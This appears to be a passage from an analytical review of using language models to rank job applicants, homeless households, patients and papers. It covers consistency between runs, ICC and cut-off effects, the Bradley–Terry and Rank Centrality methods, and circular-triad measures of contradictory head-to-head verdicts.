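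The paper reports that staged selection and shuffling each gained roughly 20 percentage points at 160 options. The results were less uniform for Llama 3.1 8B on the passage task, where a single pass was right 57.5% of the time, staged selection 71.0% and shuffling 76.5%. But when the researchers repeated shuffling with five different sets of random orders, it averaged only 54.4%, worse than the single pass. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the gain from shuffling is uncertain.

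Staged selection took 42 model calls per question, compared with about six for shuffling. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones, though the best size probably depends on the task. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that giving a model more documents to rank helped at first, because a longer list is more likely to contain the useful ones. The benefit levelled off or reversed beyond 30 documents on one task and 40 on another.

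In staged selection, if the model eliminates the right option in an early round, it cannot return in a later one. Lin and colleagues found that the right option reached the last round less often as the list grew.

When there are several places to fill, staged selection can fail even if every judgment is correct, because two strong candidates may land in the same group. Suppose an employer has 160 applicants for eight interviews, splits them at random into eight groups of 20, and interviews the best of each. Even a perfect judge would select only 5.3 of the best eight applicants on average. The other interviews would go to weaker applicants who happened to be in easier groups.

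Advancing more people from each group fixes most of this. If the best two in each group advance and the judge then picks eight from those 16, on average 7.4 of the best eight get an interview. If three advance from each group, the average rises to 7.9.

Tournament methods for ranking documents use the same idea. *TourRank* (2024) lets several documents advance from each group, repeats the tournament with shuffled orders, and uses a rough initial ranking to spread the likely best documents across groups. *ArenaRL* (2026) also spreads out the likely best entries to avoid "premature collisions". For applicants, the initial ranking needs some care because any bias in it affects which applicants are compared with each other.

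Another method, which eliminates nobody, has the model rank a small window of files at the bottom of the list, then moves the window up a few places at a time so that good files can rise. Yu and colleagues used it on lists of 20 real résumés. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards placing the accepted candidate near the top, one pass scored 55.4 and two passes scored 58.0. Further passes added almost nothing. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single pass often fails to move the best candidates to the top.

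Splitting the list may be unnecessary for a model with the right training. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) found that, after extra training, small models ranked passages better when given the whole list than when using a moving window. Only organisations that can train a model can use this approach.

### Why long lists are hard for any judge

A longer list would put more candidates in the wrong order even if the judge scored each one as accurately as on a short list. When more people apply, the candidates near the cut-off are closer in quality, so the same scoring error swaps more of them.

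Suppose applicants' true scores are evenly spaced over a 100-point scale, and a judge scores each person with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 points. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 5 × √2 = 7.1 points. With 20 applicants, neighbours are 5 points apart. The judge ranks two neighbours in the wrong order when their errors differ by more than 5 points in the wrong direction, which happens 24% of the time. With 200 applicants, neighbours are only half a point apart, and the judge ranks them in the wrong order 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

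| | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbours | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance that two neighbours swap | 24% | 47% |
| People within 5 points of a cut-off in the middle | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong selections when half are chosen | about 0.3 of 10 | about 4 of 100 |
| Chance that the best person wins a single place | 72% | 17% |

If the number of places grows with the pool, the share of wrong selections stays at 3% to 4%, though this affects more people in the larger pool. The damage is much greater when 200 people compete for one place instead of 20, because the best candidate then usually loses.

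A larger pool hurts the best applicant more than the employer. The employer gets a strong candidate from either pool, because the people who might win by mistake are nearly as good as the best applicant, and the winner's true score is on average only about two points below the best. But the best applicant's chance of getting the job falls from 72% in the smaller pool to 17% in the larger one.

Language models make more errors when candidates are close in quality. Castleman and Shen found that GPT-5 picked the better of two résumés in 98% to 99% of pairs that differed by three qualifications, but in only 83% to 90% of pairs that differed by one. They expect many applicants for competitive jobs to differ by only this much.

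Crowding could also explain the falling accuracy that Lin and colleagues found. A judge with a constant error would pick the right option less often from a longer list if the added options included close rivals, so the fall alone does not show that a model judges each option less well. The growing preference for early options and the shifting odds in Jev are better evidence of that, because a constant random error would produce neither.

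A measure of the whole ranking can miss changes in which items pass a cut-off. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that score documents in batches and were almost equally good on a standard measure of ranking quality. When the researchers reshuffled the documents, the sets from different orderings that scored above a fixed cut-off overlapped by 84% for the most consistent model and 66% for the least.

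People face the same crowding, and they may also tire. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), six people, including doctors and nurses, referred about 30 simulated patients to hospital departments. One doctor's accuracy fell by about half over the series. The models handled each case separately, and their accuracy stayed steady. Six people are too few to estimate how much a typical panel would tire.

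Extra reviews and scores, like extra orders, help most near the cut-off. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using a model's rough ranking to find a conference's borderline papers and giving those papers the additional human reviews. In the example with 200 people and 100 places, about 40 people are within 10 points of the cut-off. Scoring each of them three more times and averaging all four scores would halve their errors, if the errors are independent, and cut the wrong selections from about four to about two. That takes 120 extra scores, compared with 600 for everyone.

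## How much does the ranking change when the same list is run again?

Averaging several scores reduces error only if the scores' errors are independent. The easiest way to get another score from a language model is to run it again on the same files, with the same prompt and in the same order. In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement between such runs ranged from almost none to nearly perfect.

### Why two runs differ

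The main source of variation is that the model picks tokens at random at any temperature above 0. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different mark. Chatbot websites usually don't let users set the temperature, so anyone who pastes résumés into one has to accept this variation.

A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but the scores the model calculates for possible next words can still change slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models use more digits than this, but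 they also add far more numbers.

The order of the additions depends largely on how busy the provider is. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. According to an article from the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers. The calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026), but users cannot choose which batch their request joins.

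*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, first alone and then in four different batches. The answer was the same as the prompt alone in three of the batches, but in a batch of eight it first differed at the 58th token. One prompt isn't enough to show how often this happens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with the random draws fixed, and found that differences were rare and concentrated at a few tokens. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), rounding changes a token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

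An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can nearly eliminate this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results hardly varied across them when the software used 32 bits for each number instead of 16. Results varied more for models that reason before answering than for other models.

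Some ranking procedures add randomness of their own, by shuffling the list or by comparing only a random sample of the pairs. Using the same order or sample in every run makes the result repeatable but hides how much the result depends on that choice.

Finally, a provider may change the model, or the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt, without telling users. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), an audit of 13 versions of eight free chatbots, found results consistent with this. Each version scored copies of three invented résumés, under different names, in three successive batches. In 13 of the 39 combinations of version and résumé, the scores changed significantly between batches, when chance alone would produce about two such changes. Between the first and third batches, the average score for the strongest résumé fell by 7.7 points out of 100 with OpenAI's o4-mini, and the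 average for the weakest fell by 9.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Separate random draws for each copy would mostly cancel out in these averages, so something probably affected whole batches. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it was an update. Employers risk holding applicants scored in one week to a different standard from those scored in the next. Scoring everyone in one session reduces this risk, as does using a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one.

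### Nearly unrelated rankings of the same households

The lowest agreement between runs comes from *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a study of housing for homeless people in St. Louis. The researchers gave households' answers to official questionnaires to two small open-weight models, which they ran locally because the data were confidential. Each model saw two households at a time and picked the one that should have priority for transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model and calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

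| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Of the 325 single adults, 68 received a place in an intensive housing programme. If Llama had chosen the 68 people by its ranking, a second run would have chosen only about 22 of them again, under the normal model used earlier. DeepSeek, the more consistent model for this group, would have chosen about 30 of its 68 again.

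Pokharel and colleagues also used a regression to find which answers most influenced a household's rank. Living in a car had almost no weight in Llama's first ranking but the largest weight of any answer in its second. A regression on two mostly random rankings would also pick out different answers each time, so this difference isn't strong evidence that Llama changed its criteria.

### Steadier scores from commercial models

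Commercial models have usually been much more consistent when they score files one at a time. In Webster's audit, 10 of the 13 chatbot versions had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75 across the three runs. The table shows seven of the 13, with the typical random error in a single score.

| Model (mid-2025) | ICC between runs | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 2.5 |
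| DeepSeek V3 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 6.5 |
| o4-mini | 0.82 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 3.6 |
| Magistral | 0.29 | 5.0 |
| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 3.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied more between runs than Grok 3's, but its ICC was far higher because it gave the résumés widely different scores. With the names removed, its average scores for the three résumés were 95, 77 and 33. Grok 3 gave all three a score of 92 in every run, so its scores were useless for ranking them.

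The ICCs are also high partly because the three résumés differed so much in quality. Recruiters had scored them 76, 55 and 33 on average, so a model could get a high ICC just by telling them apart on every run. The same errors would matter more on a shortlist, where applicants are closer in quality. If the true scores of shortlisted applicants had a standard deviation of 5 points, Gemini's error of 6.5 points would give it an ICC of 5² / (5² + 6.5²) = 0.37. GPT-4o's would be 0.80.

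In a more recent study of triage, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 short case descriptions to six commercial models, three times each, on a single day in August 2026. Urologists classified each answer as recommending emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home. All three answers fell into the same category for 78% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8, the least consistent model, 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% with the Chinese health assistant Ant Afu. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

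For three of the 25 emergency cases, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend emergency care in at least one of three runs, and five of its nine answers to those cases were wrong. A majority vote over the three runs would still have missed one or two of these emergencies, while acting on the most urgent answer would have missed at most one. Using the most urgent answer would not have caused any false alarms in this test, because Claude never recommended emergency care for the 25 cases that did not need it.

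In a third study, run-to-run reliability depended heavily on what the models scored. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had four models each score 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese three times. Fifteen counselling experts also scored the sessions, eight to ten per session. The table shows the ICC for a single run of each model and for a single expert on three of the five scales.

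| Rater | Encouraging the client to talk about change | Responding to resistance to change | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| One expert | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Every rater was least consistent when scoring responses to resistance. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the sessions differed little on this measure. Gemini's consistency on overall quality was also lower because its scores averaged 4.88 out of 5, which left little room for differences between sessions.

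### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

Three runs give only a rough idea of how often a close decision changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 29 tasks, and repeated every comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the most common one. The verdict was the same all 50 times for about a third of the tasks, but for 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

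Yagubyan concludes that about one comparison in seven would give a different verdict if run again. The true figure is higher, about one in five, because either the first or the second verdict may be the unusual one.

At temperature 0, the average share of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to variation on the provider's servers. However, the main experiment randomised the order of the two answers. If the test at temperature 0 did the same, order effects may explain some of these differences.

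A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict steadier. On average, it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 votes. For the 15 least stable tasks, 15 votes gave only a 90% chance. Close comparisons need more votes because each vote adds little information. If a model picks candidate A in 90% of runs, a majority of three votes goes to A 97% of the time. If it picks A in 60% of runs, a majority of 11 votes goes to A only 75% of the time, and 51 votes raise that to only 93%.

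### Why the results are so far apart

Model size probably explains part of the gap between the household results and those of the later studies. Pokharel and colleagues also asked larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, to choose between ten pairs of households, ten times per pair, and the models mostly repeated their choices. But these household profiles were much simpler, with a few facts in a table instead of a questionnaire of up to 54 questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

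Large commercial models can also be inconsistent, as Grok 3 and Magistral were. Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily improve consistency. Webster tested a fast version and a slower, more deliberate one from each of five companies, and the slower version had the lower ICC in four of the five pairs.

The studies also gave their models different instructions. The prompt in the housing study described the two programmes but gave no criteria for deciding priority, and it required an answer without reasoning. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), three models scored 996 answers to school science questions against a reference answer and five criteria. The ICC for a single run was 0.935 for GPT, 0.945 for Qianwen and 0.977 for DeepSeek. Clear criteria probably help, but they are not enough by themselves to make scores consistent.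 Kiuchi and colleagues also gave their models written scoring criteria, and the ICC still fell as low as 0.33.

Head-to-head comparison can look less stable than scoring because it forces a choice even when two files are almost equal. When Yagubyan had the models score the same chatbot answers one at a time, the average scores of the two answers to a task differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. A single score varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so scoring each answer once would not have separated them reliably either, though two nearly equal scores at least show that the decision is close.

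Runs in the housing study also differed because each compared a new random sample of about 40% of the pairs. This contributed to the low correlations, but it can't be the main cause. With 325 single adults, each was still compared with about 130 others. If the model had always picked according to one fixed order, and the researchers had ranked the adults by the share of comparisons they won, two runs would have correlated at about 0.99.

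The sample matters much more when the picks are erratic. By the Spearman–Brown formula, comparing every pair, which would take 2.5 times as many comparisons, would raise Llama's correlation for single adults from 0.25 to about 0.45. A correlation of 0.25 implies that a typical household's chance of beating a random rival differed from 50% by two or three percentage points. These figures are rough, because Pokharel and colleagues combined the picks with a more complex method than counting wins, but they suggest most of the instability came from the picks themselves. If the second run showed the same pair in a different order, strong order effects could have made the picks even more erratic.

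### An excellent ICC can hide many changes

DeepSeek's scores in the science test were among the most consistent reported in these studies, with an ICC of 0.992 for the average of its three runs. Yet two single runs gave exactly the same score to only 72% of the answers. For GPT, the ICC of the average was 0.977, and two single runs gave exactly the same score to only 36%.

Both results can be true because the answers varied widely in quality. On a scale from 0 to 4, DeepSeek gave correct answers an average of 3.1 and off-topic answers 0.8. When its score for an answer changed between runs, the average change was about 0.36. That is small compared with the gap between correct and off-topic answers, so it barely lowers the ICC. But Zhao and Li counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 3.0, and a change of 0.36 can easily move an answer across that threshold.

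The normal model gives a rough estimate of how many people such changes would affect. Suppose the 996 answers were applications and a funder chose either the top half or the top 100.

| Scores used | ICC | Changes among 498 selected | Changes among 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, one run | 0.935 | 57 | 25 |
| DeepSeek, one run | 0.977 | 34 | 15 |
| DeepSeek, average of three runs | 0.992 | 20 | 9 |

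An intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.90 counts as excellent under common guidelines, but at 0.935 a second run would still replace a quarter of the top 100. The exact numbers would differ for real scores, which contain many ties. An organisation should still report how many people cross the cut-off between runs, as well as the ICC.

### Ten runs are not ten panel members

In the counselling study, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ICC of 0.94 and a single expert had an ICC of 0.20. Gemini's figure measures how consistently one model repeats its own scores, while the expert figure measures how well different people agree, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini was more reliable than a panel. The human equivalent of Gemini's figure would come from one expert scoring the same sessions again after forgetting the first scores. Kiuchi and colleagues also note that repeated outputs are not independent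 raters.

The difference matters most when someone averages the scores. Suppose that 30% of the variation in a model's scores reflects merit, 60% comes from errors that the model makes in every run, such as overrating polished prose, and 10% is new in each run. Two runs then correlate at 0.90. Averaging ten runs shrinks only the last part, so the correlation with merit becomes

√(0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.10/10)) = 0.57.

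Now take ten people whose scores also reflect merit for 30% of their variation, but whose errors are all independent. For their average, the correlation is

√(0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/10)) = 0.90.

| | Correlation between two | One, with merit | Average of ten, with merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Independent people | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

One run is as accurate as one person here, and the runs agree with one another far more than the people do, but ten people together are much more accurate than ten runs together. The Spearman–Brown formula would put the reliability of the ten-run average at 0.99, which correctly predicts how well it would match another ten runs of the same model, but not how well it would match a panel. Real panel members share some errors too, so ten of them would score somewhat below 0.90.

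The counselling scores contain an error that repeated runs do not remove. GPT-4-turbo produced some of the sessions with a minimal instruction and others with a structured prompt that made it reflect on what the client had said before asking a question. Experts rated the structured sessions higher for overall quality, at 3.22 against 2.39 out of 5. GPT-5.5 gave the structured sessions 4.14 and the minimal ones 4.61, and Fable 5 also rated the minimal sessions higher. These scores are averages over six sessions and three runs, so the reversal is unlikely to be random variation between runs. In their written reasons, the models often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning, while the experts criticised shallow responses to the client's feelings.

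Combining different models may improve accuracy only a little, because models can also share errors. Zhao and Li averaged each model's three runs and compared the results with the official marking of the science answers. GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen misclassified 154, 159 and 169 answers, respectively. The average of all nine runs misclassified 156, two more than GPT alone. All three models misclassified the same 89 answers, compared with about four expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 89 answers may be ambiguous or have the wrong official label.

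All runs also share the wording of the prompt, which can affect the result. Yagubyan tested a second prompt with the same meaning on ten tasks with both models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Repeating the first prompt more often would not have revealed this. Yusuf's approach of averaging grant scores over ten varied prompts handles this problem better than ten runs of one prompt, but it doesn't remove errors that the model makes with every wording.

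## Can head-to-head comparisons be combined into a coherent ranking?

Head-to-head comparisons produce separate verdicts, which software has to combine into a ranking. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking can match all three verdicts.

### Why designers prefer comparisons

Single scores often bunch together. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate machine learning papers from 1 to 10, and most ratings were 6 or 7. They then had the same model compare random pairs from a pool of 7,158 conference papers and selected the top-ranked papers. These averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 11.4 for papers selected by rating and 8.6 for papers selected at random. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation. Rating took four model calls per paper, while the comparison method kept improving quickly up to about 100,000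 comparisons, with each paper appearing in about 28 on average.

Comparisons are also less affected by week-to-week drift in a model's scores, because both files are in the same prompt and both benefit if the model becomes more lenient. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons.

Human panels have a similar problem when different people read different files. At the Spallation Neutron Source, a US research facility, at most three experts score each proposal, and each expert reads up to nine. Ding, Thomson and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) that comparing every pair would be fairer but too much work for people. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, each comparison cost about half a cent, so the 435 comparisons among 30 proposals cost about $2.

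Irrelevant features can also sway comparisons more easily than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), adding features that a model is biased toward but that have nothing to do with quality flipped about 35% of head-to-head preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. A method that separates close candidates more sharply may therefore do so for reasons unrelated to quality.

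Scores also guarantee a consistent ranking, which head-to-head comparisons do not. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest method is to count each candidate's wins. This works well if the model compares every pair. If it compares only a sample, some candidates face stronger opponents than others, and a plain count doesn't adjust for this.

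The *Bradley–Terry model* takes the opponents into account. It gives every candidate a positive number called a strength. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, then

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a strength, and the chance that one candidate beats another is its share of their combined strength. A candidate with strength 3 would therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Ernst Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The usual fitting method finds the strengths at which each candidate's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

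Suppose Anna wins two of four comparisons, all against opponents of strength 4, and Ben wins three of four, all against opponents of strength 1. Anna's strength must be 4, because 4 × 4/(4 + 4) = 2. Ben's must be 3, because 4 × 3/(3 + 1) = 3. Anna therefore ranks higher, even though Ben has more wins.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a single strength and assumes that the ratio of two candidates' strengths determines how often one beats the other. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. If C usually beats A instead, no set of strengths can reproduce the results. The software still returns a ranking, with no warning that the model doesn't fit.

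Rank Centrality (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores candidates using an imaginary random walk among them. At each step, the walker picks one of the current candidate's past opponents, and is more likely to move there the more often that opponent beat the current candidate. In the long run, the walker spends more time at stronger candidates, and each candidate's score is its share of that time. Beating a strong candidate raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the walker visits the strong candidate more often and can move from there to the winner.

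Both methods have trouble with a candidate who wins every comparison. Once the random walk reaches that candidate, it can never leave. In the Bradley–Terry model, a higher strength for that candidate always fits the results better, so there is no finite best estimate. A common fix for the walk is to have it occasionally jump to a random candidate.

The comparisons also have to link all the candidates. If a funder compares physics and biology proposals only within their own fields, the results cannot show whether the best physics proposal should rank above the best biology one. With randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons needed to link all the candidates grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues got a good ranking from less than 2% of all pairs. But when they used only about 1,000 comparisons for their 7,158 papers, most papers were never compared,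 and the selection was little better than random.

The choice among these methods usually matters less than the quality of the model's judgments. Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality and Bradley–Terry had almost identical errors in simulations. If the model compares every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as counting wins.

### Measuring contradictions

A *circular triad* is a set of three results that contradict one another, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to judge how consistent a set of comparisons is.

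There is no need to check every group of three. In a group that is not circular, exactly one candidate beats the other two. A candidate with *s* wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting these from the total number of groups leaves the circular ones:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

where *n* is the number of candidates and *T* the number of circular triads. The *coefficient of consistency*, written ζ (zeta), compares *T* with the largest number possible:

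ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

Tmax is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A ζ of 1 means there are no contradictions, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

Suppose five candidates are each compared once with every other, and they have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form ten groups of three. Adding up w(w − 1)/2 for each candidate, where w is their number of wins, gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 groups in which one candidate beats the other two. The remaining T = 10 − 7 = 3 groups are circular, meaning A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The maximum number of circular groups for five candidates is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so the coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

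A single surprising result can produce these totals. Suppose the model's comparisons all fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. That one result creates three circular triads, because A beats B, C and D, and each of them beats E. If the only upset had been B beating A, there would be no circular triads, because the results would fit a ranking with B first. ζ is therefore sensitive to upsets between candidates who are far apart in the ranking and can miss those between neighbours, including neighbours on either side of a cut-off.

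The size of the list also affects ζ. If a coin toss decided every comparison, a quarter of all groups of three would be circular on average. With five candidates, the average ζ would be 0.5, so the 0.4 in the example is slightly worse than chance. The average would fall to 0.09 with 30 candidates and 0.01 with 325. The share of groups that are circular is a safer measure for comparing lists of different lengths.

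The share of circular groups can be low on average and still high in a particular case. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular group, depending on the model. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so a single circular one is a minor fault. For one document, however, 30% of Mistral Small 3.1's groups were circular, which is more than random choices would produce on average. An employer should therefore measure the share on its own applicants rather than rely on a published average.

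Models also differ in how often their judgments contradict each other. In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the models that a statistical method rated less reliable had more circular results.

### Where the contradictions come from

One source of contradictions between head-to-head comparisons is the order in which the options are listed. Suppose three applicants are equally good and the model always picks whoever is listed first. If the prompts list A before B, B before C, and C before A, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three choices. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) identifies position bias as a key cause of such contradictions. For stronger models, comparing each pair in both orders reduced the contradictions more than choosing the order at random.

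Random variation between calls also produces circular groups. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the better candidate wins every comparison with the same probability *p*. The expected share of circular groups is p(1 − p). When *p* is 80%, that share is 16%, and ζ for a long list is about 0.36.

A model's choices can also contradict each other without any randomness or order effect. Suppose it compares three academics two at a time on teaching, research and leadership, and each time picks the one who is better on at least two of those criteria.

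| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A | B | C |
| Research | B | C | A |
| Leadership | C | A | B |

Applicant A beats B on teaching and leadership, B beats C on teaching and research, and C beats A on research and leadership. Each comparison favors the applicant who is stronger on two of the three criteria, so repeating the comparisons would produce the same cycle. To rank the three, the employer has to decide how much each criterion counts.

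### Coherent within a run, stable between runs

Rankings can differ between runs even when each run contains few contradictions. A judge who drew up a random ranking each morning and followed it all day would have a ζ of 1 every day, but Monday's ranking would be unrelated to Tuesday's. Conversely, a judge who gave the same contradictory verdicts every day would have a low ζ, yet the final ranking would never change.

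In *Can LLMs Rank?* (June 2026), Pokharel and colleagues measured both properties in three small open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They used questionnaires from three groups of homeless people in St. Louis and the records of 500 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They asked the models which household was more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now, and which emergency patient staff should see first. In both cases, they asked for a short reason and allowed ties.

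Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs, and Rank Centrality turned the results into a ranking. The researchers estimated ζ from the groups of three in which the model had compared all three pairs. About 6.4% of groups qualify (0.4³), which is about 360,000 groups for 325 people. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a new random sample of pairs and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau.

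| Group | People or households | Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | ζ within a run | 0.93 | 0.84 | middle |
| | | Tau between runs | 0.90 | 0.85 | highest |
| Families | 698 | ζ within a run | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| | | Tau between runs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Young people | 561 | ζ within a run | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| | | Tau between runs | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
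| Emergency patients | 500 | ζ within a run | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| | | Tau between runs | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Llama was the most coherent model in all four groups. Qwen was the least coherent in three of them, yet its rankings were the most stable between runs in all four. It was clearly more stable than the other models for families, but only very slightly more stable for young people and emergency patients. With only two runs per model, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

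In the figures above, all three models did far better than chance, with roughly 2% to 5% of groups circular, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A tau of 0.90 means about one pair in twenty changed order between runs. The rankings were much more stable than in the earlier study of the same households, where the prompt gave no criteria and allowed no reasoning.

Qwen could be both the least coherent and the most stable if it made mostly the same contradictory choices in both runs. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, so a model would usually give the same answer to the same prompt. Llama could show the opposite pattern if it erred mostly on pairs ranked close together, since such errors change the ranking but create few triads. The study doesn't test either explanation.

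### What happens as people are added

Pokharel and colleagues also checked how the two measures changed with the number of people. Agreement between runs rose with group size because each person took part in more comparisons, from about 12 in a group of 30 to about 130 among the 325 single adults.

The share of circular groups of three stayed roughly constant as the list grew. Pokharel and colleagues contrast this with a Bradley–Terry simulation, in which such groups become rare in longer lists. At a noise level where neighbours in the ranking come out in the wrong order 43% of the time, about 4% of groups are circular with 30 people and about 0.05% with 300. The researchers conclude that language models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which large differences are much easier to judge than small ones.

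The evidence does not support that conclusion. The simulation places people at equal distances along a scale, so each new person makes the scale longer. With 300 people, most groups of three include people so far apart that the group almost never forms a circle. A real applicant pool usually grows by adding people within much the same range of quality. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formula shows that if candidates are drawn at random from a fixed population, the expected share of circular groups does not depend on how many candidates there are. This also holds under Bradley–Terry.

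The second reason is that the researchers drew random subsets of people from the comparisons they already had, rather than collecting new verdicts for each list size. Drawing three people at random from a random subset is the same as drawing three at random from the whole group. The expected share of circular groups is therefore the same at every list size, and any judge would pass this test, whatever pattern its errors followed.

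Because the share of contradictions is constant, an organisation can compare every pair in a random sample of 30 files, which takes 435 comparisons, and estimate how many contradictions to expect in the full pool before paying for the rest. The sample will not show how stable the final ranking will be, because stability also depends on the number of comparisons per person.

### What to do when a check fails

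If ζ is high but two runs disagree, Pokharel and colleagues recommend comparing more pairs. The model's verdicts mostly fit a single order, but there are too few of them to place everyone accurately. This works when the runs differ because they sampled different pairs. It would not help if the model's ranking itself changes between runs, because more comparisons within one run would only measure that run's ranking more precisely. Comparing every pair in two separate runs on a small sample would distinguish the two cases.

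If ζ is low, the judgments themselves conflict. Comparing new pairs won't fix this, because they would contain the same share of contradictions. Repeating the same pairs can help if the conflicts come from random variation, although the researchers say that no amount of additional data will. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 repeats usually settles a verdict. In the example where the better candidate wins 80% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes would raise that to 99%, and ζ would rise from 0.36 to about 0.95.

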